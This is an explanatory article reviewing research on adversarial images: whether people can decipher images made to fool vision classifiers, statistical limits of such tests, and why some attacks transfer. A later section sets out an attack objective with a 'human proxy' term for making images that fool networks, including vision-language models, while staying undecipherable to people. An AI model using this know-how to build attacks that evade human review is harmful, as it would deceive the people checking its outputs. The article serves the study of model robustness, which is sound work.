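| Images made to fool a digit classifier | 4.55% | 35.86% |

People's agreement with a digit classifier was close to chance on most of the images made to fool it, but more than a third of people agreed with it on one of those images, and over half agreed with it on one square of static. People can therefore sometimes decipher evolved static, even though it looks like nothing at first.

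Firestone noted that people had beaten chance on the digit patterns, even though the researchers had thought them "completely uninterpretable". Dujmović and colleagues attributed this to people's preference for answering "0" and "1", which made up 16.8% and 14.26% of responses. When they analysed only 16 of the 20 digit images to account for this preference, average agreement was 10.2%, which they call exact chance.

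This answer doesn't quite work. Each kind of image included one picture per digit, so someone who always says "0" will match the machine on exactly one picture in ten, and favouring any digit can't raise the average above that. If the four missing images were the ones for 0 and 1, guessing would match just under 9% of the time on the rest, because nearly a third of the answers went to those two digits and the remaining answers were spread over eight. People probably did get a little information from the digit patterns.

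The wording of a label can also matter. People were reluctant to call one image a "lesser panda", and Firestone suspected that many of them didn't know what that was. ImageNet also lists the animal as "red panda", and the image has a red patch in its middle, so he predicted that people would have picked that name more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues replied that people also did no better than chance on images labelled "cheetah" and "soccer ball", which everyone knows. They added that if the word "red" did help, that would support their view that people were guessing from colour. That may be so, but whether the image counted as decipherable would then depend on which of its two official names people were shown.

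### Static that nobody deciphered

For the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made their own images with Foolbox, a free software package for attacking neural networks. They attacked two networks, AlexNet and the newer ResNet-18. Starting from random pixels, they used the network's gradient to adjust the image until the network gave a chosen label more than 99% confidence. The resulting images looked like television static.

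On each trial, people saw three of these images beside five photographs of an object and had to choose the image that contained that object, so chance was one in three. Average agreement was at chance for both networks. The researchers also tested each image separately, and none scored above chance by a statistically significant margin.

This is the best evidence that a standard attack can already produce only undecipherable images. The researchers generated the static themselves and describe no step in which anyone removed decipherable images. They also gave people a fair amount of help, with photographs to compare against and only two wrong images to rule out. Because they checked each image separately, an average could not conceal a few easy ones, as it could with the digits.

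Firestone, who disliked most of the paper, called this experiment its "most interesting contribution" and agreed that it "really does show chance-level classification". He had objected to a line in the draft that said it was "easy" to generate images with no agreement, because most of the experiments had found some. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the line referred only to this experiment, the only one for which they had generated the images. They changed the line to say that "well-known methods" can generate such images.

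Zhou and Firestone's participants had done better than chance with static made by the evolutionary algorithm, but the new static was made by following a gradient. People may therefore be able to decipher the images from one attack and not those from another, even if both kinds look equally meaningless at a glance.

The new static also falls short of Zhou and Firestone's ideal, because people didn't reject the machine's labels as they did with the worst patterns. They seem to have had no idea whether the labels fit. The gradient attack seems to make undecipherable images without human help, but no experiment here found an attack that makes only images whose labels people reject.

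### Is the static too fine for the eye?

Firestone thinks people may be unable to decipher the static because their eyesight is limited. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, but the eye can't resolve very fine detail or very faint contrast. The pattern that the network responds to may therefore never reach the parts of the brain that recognise objects. If so, people and networks might still recognise objects in similar ways.

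As support, he cites *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues built their attack on models that imitate the first stages of human vision, and chose image changes that transfer strongly between models. The altered images influenced people's answers, but Firestone's description of such images as "quite decipherable to humans" is too strong. According to Dujmović and colleagues, people saw the pictures for only about 70 milliseconds, and the changes lowered their accuracy by less than 10%. The experiment suggests that attacks designed around human vision can sway people, but it didn't test whether people fail to decipher static because of their eyesight.

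Dujmović and colleagues argue that eyesight can't be the main explanation for the gap between people and machines, partly because the same algorithm made both the patterns that people could decipher and the ones they couldn't. It would be odd if the network relied on invisible details only in the second group. Firestone agrees about the patterns but says his point about static is still unanswered. He is right, because the argument needs both decipherable and undecipherable images, and none of the new static was decipherable. When he raised this in his review, Dujmović and colleagues replied only that they were "pleased the reviewer likes this experiment".

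Their other reason is that many attacks make changes anyone can see, such as altering a picture's colours or turning an object to an unusual angle, and the network still gets the picture wrong. This is a good argument against using eyesight to explain every difference between people and networks. But a visible change could fool a network in one picture and an invisible change could fool it in another, so the argument doesn't settle whether eyesight explains the difference with the static.

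Newer evidence makes the eyesight explanation harder to apply. Google DeepMind (2024) described experiments in which people saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different faint change. One change made a network answer "cat" and the other made it answer "truck". Neither change altered any pixel by more than 2 levels on the usual scale of 256. When asked which picture was more "cat-like", people chose the one altered towards "cat" more than half the time. Even changes this faint can evidently reach the brain and affect people's choices. This doesn't show that the information in the static also reaches the brain, but faintness alone doesn't rule it out.

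A more direct test would be to blur the static about as much as the eye does and run the network on it again. If its answer stayed the same, the detail it relied on would be coarse enough for people to see, and eyesight couldn't explain their failure. If the answer changed, Firestone's explanation would be much more plausible.

It may not matter to an attacker whether people can't decipher an image because of their eyes or their brains. But the cause could matter if the viewing conditions changed. If the problem is eyesight, people might decipher the same image when someone enlarges it or increases its contrast.

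### What would it take to prove "only"?

No experiment can prove that an attack will never produce a decipherable image, because the next one might always be the exception. What an experiment can do is put an upper limit on how common the exceptions are. Suppose that a share p of an attack's output is decipherable, and that researchers draw n images at random. The chance that all n are undecipherable is

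(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the output is decipherable and the researchers draw 59 images, this comes to

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

which is just under 5%. So if all 59 turn out to be undecipherable, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the attack's images are decipherable. For an attacker who makes 10,000 images, that would still allow almost 500 decipherable ones. Getting the limit down to 1% would take 299 images.

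The calculation only works if the images are a random sample. Such a sample is harder to get from the evolutionary algorithm, because images from the same run can be closely related. It is easier with gradient static, since each image can start from its own random noise. The limit also applies only to the attack as tested, so changing the network, the settings or the foils would require a new test.

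It also assumes that the researchers judge every image correctly, which is difficult with a realistic number of people. In the static experiment, chance was one in three, so if all 200 people judged an image by guessing, about 67 would be right. Dujmović and colleagues used a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, so an image would need about 81 correct answers, or roughly 40%, to count as significantly above chance.

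Suppose that people can partly decipher an image, and that 38% of all people would choose it correctly. A group of 200 would give 76 correct answers on average, which is too few to be significantly above chance. The test would miss this image about three times in four. If the true figure were 40%, the test would still miss it about half the time. So "not significantly above chance" means only that the researchers didn't find convincing evidence that people could decipher the image, not that people were guessing.

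To show that people were guessing, researchers would have to decide how small a difference from chance is too small to matter, then collect enough answers to rule out anything bigger. With 200 people, a score of exactly one in three is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 27% to 40%. Ruling out a difference of five percentage points would take more than 340 people per image, even if they scored exactly one in three. The experiments described by Google DeepMind suggest that very faint changes can have small effects on people, so a large enough study might find slight agreement for many images that look undecipherable today.

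Missed images weaken the limit on the attack's output. If the test overlooks half of the decipherable images, the limit doubles:

| Images tested, with none above chance | Upper limit on the decipherable share | Upper limit if the test misses half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

Dujmović and colleagues report how many people took part in the static experiment but not how many images each person saw, so it's unclear which row applies. If there were 20 images, the attack could still produce a decipherable image as often as about one time in seven, or more than one time in four if the test missed half of the decipherable images. The stimuli are public, so anyone can count them and work out the limit.

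Testing many images can also produce false positives. An image that people can't decipher at all still has up to a 2.5% probability of scoring significantly above chance by luck. With 59 such images, at least one would do so about three times in four, so a single significant result wouldn't show that an attack was imperfect.

The researchers could raise the standard to keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%. Each image would then need about 89 correct answers out of 200 instead of 81. But the test would detect an image with a true rate of correct answers of 40% only about one time in nine, and the limit on the share of decipherable images would be much weaker. A better solution is to keep the lower standard and retest any image that meets it with a new group of people. An image that passed by luck will usually fail the retest, and a decipherable image will have another chance to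 pass. With 200 people for each of 59 images, the first round alone would take 11,800 answers, or 1,180 people judging ten images each.

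## Why are some adversarial images decipherable?

People could decipher many of the evolved patterns but not the gradient static, even though networks were highly confident about both. Zhou and Firestone offered a guess about what makes an image decipherable, which they called the "knowable noise" conjecture. According to the conjecture, people will tend to see a resemblance between an adversarial image and the machine's label if three conditions hold:

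1. **Visibility:** a physical sensor such as the eye can pick up the noise.
2. **Transfer:** the image fools other machines too, and it is robust, so it still works after something like a small rotation.
3. **Accuracy:** the machine under attack recognises a wide range of images as well as people do.

They explain the visibility condition most fully. Changes like the one in the panda photograph are often too small to alter any pixel that a monitor displays, and some attacks use pixel values that no screen can show. Faint changes also tend to transfer badly, and a slight rotation or rescaling usually restores the network's original answer. They say less about accuracy, but they presumably think that a poor classifier can go wrong for many reasons, whereas a good one must have learned what the objects look like.

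The conjecture matters in practice because someone who wants to fool a car's cameras needs robust images with visible noise and probably faces an accurate model. If the conjecture is right, this attacker will mostly get decipherable images. A few exceptions wouldn't refute it, because it only describes what attacks "tend to" produce, but an attack that met all three conditions and still produced mostly undecipherable images would. The gradient static would qualify only if it also transferred and survived rotation.

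Most of the evidence comes from researchers who were asking other questions, and it bears on one condition at a time.

### Features that networks share and people miss

One argument for the transfer condition is that noise that fools many networks can't rely only on a quirk of one network. It has to exploit something they share. They were all trained to recognise the same objects, so this is probably what those objects look like, which people also know. Zhou and Firestone suggest that shared visual features may help explain both why adversarial images transfer and why people can decipher them.

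Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks also share features that people can't see, which is a reason to doubt the last step.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are only two labels, cat (y = +1) and dog (y = −1), and that f has an average of zero and a variance of one. The feature is *useful* if it goes along with the correct label on average:

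E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over all pictures. It is *robust* if it stays useful after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

For example, suppose some fine texture gives f = +1 for 80% of cats and −1 for the other 20%, and the reverse for an equal number of dogs. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a faint change can flip the texture in every picture, the second average drops to −1, so the feature is useful but not robust. A network trained only for accuracy will rely on the texture because it works well on ordinary photographs, and an attacker can then flip the texture to make the network misclassify a picture.

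To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. They chose a new label for each photograph, usually a wrong one.
2. They altered the photograph faintly until an ordinary network gave it that label.
3. They filed the altered photograph under the new label, so that a picture of a dog might now count as a cat.
4. They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

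They did this with CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts many of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

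The last row is the most striking. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from what is plainly visible will call dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so the faint changes contained real information about cats, and the network learned from it even though the pictures showed dogs. The result with random labels is slightly weaker evidence, because Gabriel Goh found that a network could get a small part of that accuracy from robust features that leak into the altered pictures.

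The same features seem to explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. Preetum Nakkiran designed changes that would not transfer, and found that they couldn't be used to train a good classifier.

So an image can transfer because of something that networks share and people don't notice. This weakens the argument for the transfer condition, but it isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, because the changes were faint and the conjecture only covers visible ones.

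It is also unclear whether people can make sense of these features. Ilyas and colleagues call them "incomprehensible to humans", but their definition of a non-robust feature depends only on which changes the attacker may make, not on what people can understand. Later papers disagree about what the features contain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these small patterns are entangled with features that people do use, which would make them more interpretable than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss them because our eyesight isn't sharp enough or because our minds can't grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. If the noise does contain something recognisable, it should be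 possible to extract it.

### Averaging the attacks on 270 networks

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues tried averaging the changes made against many networks. They suspected that a change made against one network looks like static because the gradient is noisy and because each network has learned only some of an object's features, so the change contains only fragments of the object. Averaging should remove the noise and put the fragments together.

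They took 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 ImageNet classes, and made ten copies of each with a little random noise added. They then ran an untargeted gradient attack on every copy with each of 270 networks. For each photograph, they averaged the resulting 2,700 changes pixel by pixel.

To see why this removes noise, suppose that attack number i changes a certain pixel by s + nᵢ. Here s is the part that all the networks agree on and nᵢ is noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The average of N changes is

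s + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / N

If the N noise terms are independent and each has a typical size of σ, they mostly cancel when averaged, leaving noise of typical size σ/√N. The shared part s doesn't shrink. For N = 2,700, √N is about 52, so if s was a tenth as large as the noise before averaging, it is about five times as large as the noise afterward.

That is the best case. The ten copies attacked on one network all reflect that network's quirks, which averaging those copies doesn't remove. If quirks make up most of the noise, there are effectively 270 independent changes instead of 2,700, and s is only about 1.6 times as large as the noise. Networks with related designs probably also share some quirks, which would reduce the benefit further.

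Averaging keeps whatever features the networks share, whether or not people can see them. The outlines of sharks and frogs appeared in the averages, so the networks share some features that people can see. If they shared only features that people cannot see, the averages would have been cleaner but still meaningless.

Menn and colleagues divided the 200 averages into four sets and showed each set to 12 people, who chose from the 20 class names. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scores for each set, people named the right object 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

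The "right object" was the one in the original photograph, though, so people were naming the source label rather than the machine's. The attack had worked largely by laying a faint negative of the object over it, which reduced its contrast. The researchers inverted the averages to turn the negatives back into positives, adjusted their brightness and contrast, and showed them without the photographs. A person who said "tree frog" had recognised what the attack was erasing, but hadn't worked out why one network answered "African chameleon" after the researchers subtracted the frog-shaped pattern from the photograph.

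People saw the pattern only after someone had extracted and amplified it. No pixel value in the attacked photographs had changed by more than about 5 levels out of 256, so the 80.7% doesn't mean that the photographs themselves are decipherable.

Targeted attacks would be a better test, because they should add features of the machine's label. When Menn and colleagues averaged attacks that pushed a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the cat's fur turned orange and its stripes became stronger. A hen pushed towards "cock" grew a larger, redder crest. But both examples involve similar animals, and people weren't asked to identify the altered images. The researchers explain that there are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, so different networks change the picture differently and the features tend to cancel when the attacks are averaged.

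They also suggest that recognisable features may partly explain the strange training results of Ilyas and colleagues, since a dog image labelled "cat" might contain some real cat features. This is plausible for similar classes but harder to believe for labels chosen at random, which often pair things as different as cars and snakes.

The averages are more informative about transfer. To compare them fairly with an ordinary attack on a single ResNet-50, the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size and added them to the photographs. They tested the resulting images on four networks that were not used to make the averages, including the ResNet-50.

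| Networks tested | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | After the attack on the ResNet-50 | After the averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other networks, on average | 81.3% | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| The ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

The ordinary attack always succeeded against the network it was made for but was much weaker against the others, while the averaged attack worked almost equally well on all four. We would expect this if the ordinary attack depends mostly on one network's quirks and averaging keeps what the networks share. The part that transfers is also the part in which people can see an object, which is good evidence that transfer and human vision are linked.

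Another test supports this. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the averaged change inside the object's outline, the networks' accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack method. When they kept only the part outside the outline, accuracy was between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though that part covered a larger area.

People saw only the averages, so we don't know how well they would have done with the change from a single network. The researchers tested the network VGG-16 instead. It classified 56% of the averages correctly but only 5.5% of the single-network changes, which is about chance. However, people did far better than VGG-16 on the averages, so they might also have recognised some of the single-network changes that it couldn't. With MNIST digits, the researchers could see shapes even in the single-network changes.

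### Do more accurate networks make more human mistakes?

If the accuracy condition matters, attacks should become easier to decipher as networks improve. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, come closest to testing this on a large scale. They attacked 283 networks, including older convolutional networks and newer vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph and network, they looked for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer.

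More accurate networks tended to need larger changes. The rank correlation between accuracy and size of change was 0.70, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Larger changes are easier to see, so attacks on more accurate networks are more likely to meet the visibility condition.

The researchers also compared the location of the changes with ClickMe maps, in which people had marked the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. The more accurate a network was, the less the attacks on it overlapped with these parts (the correlation between accuracy and overlap was −0.53). For MixNet-L, which is about 79% accurate, the average correlation between the attack and the ClickMe map was 0.38. For the most accurate network, at almost 90%, it was −0.15, so the attacks tended to change the parts that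 people consider unimportant.

This measures where an attack changes the image, not whether people can decipher the change, so it counts against the conjecture less than it appears to. An attacker could cover a monkey's face with static or with the features of a dog, and both would count as hitting the face. Conversely, the corner noise in the LaVAN images would overlap poorly with a ClickMe map, yet people could decipher all of them. Linsley and colleagues used untargeted attacks and didn't ask anyone to guess the machine's label.

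The trend may also be due more to network design than to accuracy. Attacks on vision transformers had to be larger than attacks on convolutional networks, and overlapped less with the parts of the image that people use. If the most accurate networks are mostly transformers, both correlations will partly be due to that change in design.

Linsley and colleagues increased the overlap by training 14 networks with a method called the neural harmonizer, which penalizes a network when the parts of a picture that most affect its answer differ from the parts that people marked. They used marks for nearly 200,000 photographs. Attacks on these networks concentrated more on the parts people had marked than attacks on any of the other networks did. In a picture of a monkey, for example, the attack distorted the face and left the rest alone.

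Fooling the harmonised networks also took larger changes than fooling similar networks trained in the usual way. The researchers expect attacks on harmonised networks to affect people as well as machines, which would make the attacks less useful. That is reasonable, but distorting a monkey's face might only make it hard for people to recognise, without making it look like what the machine classified it as.

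### What adversarial training does to the noise

Researchers have directly tested what people see after another kind of training. In *adversarial training*, a computer attacks each training picture and then adjusts the network to give the correct label anyway. Instead of minimising the ordinary loss, it minimises

E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)]

which is the average loss after the worst allowed change to each picture. A network trained like this can't rely on features that a small change can flip, so it has to find others.

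Menn and colleagues suggest that this also removes noise from the gradient. Their argument is easiest to follow with a simple model that multiplies two pixel values by weights and adds the results. If the two pixels always have the same value in ordinary pictures, only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of 3 and −2 give the same answers as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs add up to 1. But an attacker can move the pixels separately:

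- With weights of 3 and −2, raising the first pixel by ε and lowering the second by ε changes the score by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε.
- With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the most the attacker can do is raise both pixels by ε, which changes the score by ε.

Adversarial training favours even weights because they limit the damage an attack can do. With even weights, the best attack also brightens or darkens neighbouring pixels together, as a real object would. When the weights are uneven, it brightens one pixel and darkens its neighbour, which looks like static across a whole picture.

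In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested what people see in images made from both kinds of network. To make each image, which they called a *model metamer*, they recorded the numbers that a photograph produced at some stage inside a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same numbers. The network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph, so a metamer that people cannot recognize is effectively a fooling image.

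People saw each metamer briefly and chose from 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Metamers made from the early stages of a network looked much like the original photographs. Those made from the last stages of ten ordinary networks often looked like noise, and people did little better than chance at categorizing them. Five of the ten networks had been trained on larger datasets, but this didn't solve the problem.

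Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier for people to recognise, although still harder than photographs. Training with random noise of the same size didn't have this effect, so the training has to use deliberate attacks. But greater resistance to attack doesn't reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 networks, the two had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher than ordinary ones on both. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

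Feather and colleagues also provide what may be the best evidence on the accuracy condition, which requires good performance on "a wide array of images". They compared the networks on two tests with unusual pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings. A network's performance on these tests was not significantly correlated with how recognisable its metamers were (−0.16 and −0.17).

Transfer was a much better guide. People's success or failure at recognising a network's metamers usually matched that of other networks. Some of this agreement is trivial, because early-stage metamers look almost like photographs. But late-stage metamers fit the pattern too. Other networks generally couldn't recognise those from an ordinary ResNet-50, and both they and people did better with those from adversarially trained versions.

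Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether an attack on an adversarially trained network can change what people see in a photograph. Metamers don't show this because they aren't made to look like something new. They took an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, and used each network to push pictures from nine classes, such as dogs, birds and crabs, towards each of the other eight.

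They limited the total change to 30, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale. A change of 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture moves each value by about 20 levels out of 256. People can see a change of that size, but random noise that large doesn't stop them from recognising the object.

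The researchers recruited 119 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose which of the nine class names fit best. When the pictures were altered using the best of the adversarially trained networks, people chose the target class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Altering pictures using the ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target class, up to the same limit. In a separate experiment with untargeted attacks, about 90% of people's answers did not match what the original picture showed.

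A network trained against moderate attacks was better at changing people's answers than one trained against weak attacks, but training against still stronger attacks brought no further improvement.

These pictures are more than decipherable. The alterations often changed what people said they saw, even though nobody had asked them to guess a machine's answer or offered them a label they would never have considered. For an attacker this is a failure, like the altered 4 that turns into a real 9.

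Gaziv and colleagues also started from random noise instead of photographs, and people then chose the target class 70% of the time. People did no better than chance with the gradient static, which Dujmović and colleagues made in a similar way with ordinary networks. The two experiments used different tasks and labels, so the comparison is imperfect. But in the photograph experiment, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks shared a design, an attack method and a limit on how much the image could change, so training is the most likely explanation for the difference.

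The 60% average for altered photographs probably combines convincing and unconvincing pictures. Gaziv and colleagues think it may not be possible to reach every class from every picture with a change this small. When they started from random noise, the results for some classes often looked unconvincing. They included pictures judged by as few as two people, which is too few to show which individual pictures are decipherable.

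### Models that answer in words

All of these experiments used classifiers that have to pick from a fixed list of labels even when none fits, which is one explanation for their strange answers. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in ordinary language. The explanation is weaker for them because they can reply that a picture shows static, or nothing in particular.

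Attackers can still fool these models. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes images altered with the help of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. Claude 3.5 described an altered photograph of a pizza as chickens, probably in a farm or barn, and GPT-4 described three chickens behind a wire fence. Several image search services also returned chickens. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) examines much fainter changes, of at most 4 levels out of 255, in 7,035 altered images and 1,920 altered videos. Qwen3-VL performed tasks such as naming the main object, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged its replies.

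Such results show how the models answer, but published experiments on what people see in these images are hard to find. The altered pizza would be a good test of the conjecture if its noise is visible and it still fools the models when rotated slightly. If the conjecture is right, people should be able to see something chicken-like in it, because it fools several capable systems built by different companies. If most images of this kind were undecipherable, that would be the clearest evidence yet against the conjecture.

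### Which of the three conditions matter?

**Visibility** helps make an adversarial image decipherable, but it isn't enough. The gradient static is plainly visible, yet nobody could decipher it, and images made with the ordinary ResNet-50 didn't move people towards a target class even when the limit allowed visible changes. Visibility isn't strictly necessary either, since the faint changes in the Google DeepMind experiments nudged people towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

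**Transfer** between networks has the most support as an explanation. The averaged attacks transferred well and contained recognisable objects, and people could also recognise most of the metamers that other networks recognised. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks made with adversarially trained networks affected people and also transferred better to a second network of the same kind. But transfer doesn't guarantee that people can decipher an image, because networks can share information that isn't apparent to people, as Ilyas and colleagues showed. The evolved patterns that fooled at least nine networks out of ten were decipherable only when the foils were random. Whether those patterns count for or against the conjecture depends on how close a resemblance it requires.

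The conjecture would fit the evidence better if its third condition concerned how the network was trained rather than how accurate it is. Networks that coped better with unusual pictures didn't have more recognisable metamers, and attacks on more accurate networks overlapped less with the parts of a picture that people use. Adversarial training had a large effect on what people saw, even though it usually makes networks less accurate on ordinary photographs.

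This suggests that attackers face a trade-off. They can fairly easily make undecipherable images by attacking one ordinary network, but those images may not work on any other. Changes that work on many networks are more likely to contain something that people recognise. To make undecipherable images that work on many networks, an attacker would have to find features that networks share with one another but not with people.

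## Can an attack be designed to avoid decipherable images?

An attacker who wants undecipherable images that also work on many networks could add a *human proxy* to the attack, which is a program that predicts what people would see in an image. The attack could then look for changes that raise the target network's score for a wrong label while lowering the share of people predicted to pick that label.

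### Writing the objective

Suppose the attacker wants a network to read a handwritten 4 as a 9. The source label s is 4 and the machine's label t is 9. The attack searches for the altered picture x′ with the lowest value of

J(x′) = −log M(t, x′) − λ log(1 − G(t, x′)) − μ log V(s, x′)

while keeping every pixel value within ε of the original.

- M(t, x′) is the target network's score for 9. Its term is close to zero when the network is confident and grows as the confidence falls.
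- G(t, x′) is the share of people who, according to the proxy, would choose 9 if asked to guess the machine's answer. Its term is close to zero when almost nobody would.
- V(s, x′) is the share who, according to the proxy, would say that they see a 4. Its term keeps the source label visible.
- λ and μ are weights that the attacker sets to decide how much people's answers count.

Suppose both weights are 1 and the network gives 9 a score of 98%. If the proxy predicts that 2% of people would guess 9 and 95% would see a 4, J is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.09. If the attack has accidentally drawn a real 9, and the proxy predicts that 90% would guess 9 and 5% would see a 4, J is 0.02 + 2.30 + 3.00 = 5.32. An attack that used only the network's score would rate both pictures at 0.02.

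A fooling image has no source label, so the attacker drops the last term. Pushing G towards zero is meant to produce rejected images. An attacker who only needs undecipherable images could stop applying the penalty once G reaches the chance level.

One ordinary classifier is a poor choice for both G and V, because what people see differs from what they can guess. Suppose the classifier gives the altered digit 95% for 4, the true digit, 4% for 9 and 1% for everything else. The low score for 9 makes the attack look successful. But Zhou and Firestone didn't offer the true digit as an option, and people who guessed in proportion to the remaining scores would pick 9 four times out of five. A useful proxy has to predict people's guesses among the wrong labels, even when those labels all score far below the right one.

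The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes a published "friend-safe" attack with a similar structure. It alters a photograph of a face so that an "enemy" system misidentifies the person while a "friend" system still identifies them correctly. The attack minimises the sum of three losses, one for each system and one for the amount of distortion. Replacing the friend system with a human proxy would give the attack a term that keeps the source label visible, but no term that stops people from guessing the machine's label.

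### Setting one model against another

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, came closer to the full objective, though they wanted to find out which models see most like people. They searched for images that two models label differently. For models A and B and labels a and b, they gave each image the score

min { p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

where p_A(a) is the probability that model A assigns to a being in the image. The score is high only if A reports a and not b, while B reports b and not a. They started from random noise and followed the gradient uphill, keeping images that scored at least 0.75. The models gave each label its own yes-or-no probability, so they could also report that an image contained none of the labels.

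If A is the attacker's target and B is a proxy for people, this is nearly the objective above. The search raises A's score for a wrong label, lowers B's score for that label and moves B toward a different one.

Whether it worked depended on the models. Most image classifiers are *discriminative*, meaning they learn only to tell labels apart. When Golan and colleagues paired two such digit models, one would confidently label an image a 3 and the other would label it a 7, though the image meant nothing to people. When they paired a discriminative model with ABS, a *generative* model that has learned what images of each digit look like, people almost always saw a digit, and it matched ABS's label. People and ABS both classified one image as a 7, but a discriminative network classified it as a 3. For anyone attacking that network, this is a rejected image, and the search produced it without consulting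 people.

Golan and colleagues then showed 720 of the disputed digit images and 100 ordinary digits to 30 people, who rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. ABS predicted these ratings best of the nine models, but the other participants' average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

They repeated the test with CIFAR-10 photographs, using seven models, two batches of 420 disputed images and 60 people. JEM-20, a hybrid of the discriminative and generative approaches, was the best predictor. A simple generative model came second on digits but last on photographs, so an attacker can't assume that a good proxy for one kind of image will be good for another.

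Tests on ordinary pictures would not have identified the best proxies either. The discriminative models predicted people's ratings of unaltered digits better than ABS did, so an attacker who chose a proxy for its accuracy on those digits would have passed over ABS, the model that worked.

Golan and colleagues point out that their method needs human judgement only once, after the search has finished. When two models disagree about an image, at least one of them must be wrong, but a person still has to judge which. An attacker who skips that step is assuming that the proxy was right.

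### Attacks that aim at people

Other researchers have used networks as stand-ins for people to make changes that people respond to. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, after giving each one a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They changed pixel values by 32 levels out of 256, which people could easily notice. 38 people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

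A noticeable pattern might cause mistakes just by degrading the picture, so the researchers also tested the same patterns upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the pattern the right way up than upside down.

In another condition, neither option was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the target, here "dog", more than half the time, so these images were decipherable, at least in a glimpse. The effect was clear only when people answered quickly.

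*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives effect sizes for the brief presentations and reports in full the faint-change experiments that Google DeepMind described. The table gives Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, values around 0.2 are small and those around 0.5 are medium.

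| Task | Viewing time | Pixel change, out of 256 levels | People | Result | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the true label and the attack's target | 63 or 71 ms | 32 | 38 | Error rate 4 to 9 points higher than with the pattern upside down | 0.66 |
| The same choice, cats and dogs only | Unlimited | 32 | 50 | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with the pattern upside down | 0.45 |
| Choose which of two altered copies looks more like the target | Unlimited | 2 | About 390 | 52% chose the copy altered towards it | 0.18 |

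Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the large changes may have raised error rates partly by covering important parts of the picture. That doesn't explain the last row, where people gave different answers about the same two copies depending on which label the question named. The effect grew as the change increased from 2 levels to 16, but people still made few errors when asked to name what a single altered picture showed.

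An attacker could reverse this method and look for changes that fool the target but don't affect the other networks. But those networks would be a weak guide to how people respond. Veerabadran and colleagues compared how strongly each image swayed people with how strongly it swayed a network they hadn't used to make it. The rank correlations were only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Random variation in people's answers must be part of the reason the correlations are so low, but they still give little reason to think that an image with no effect on a network will have none on people.

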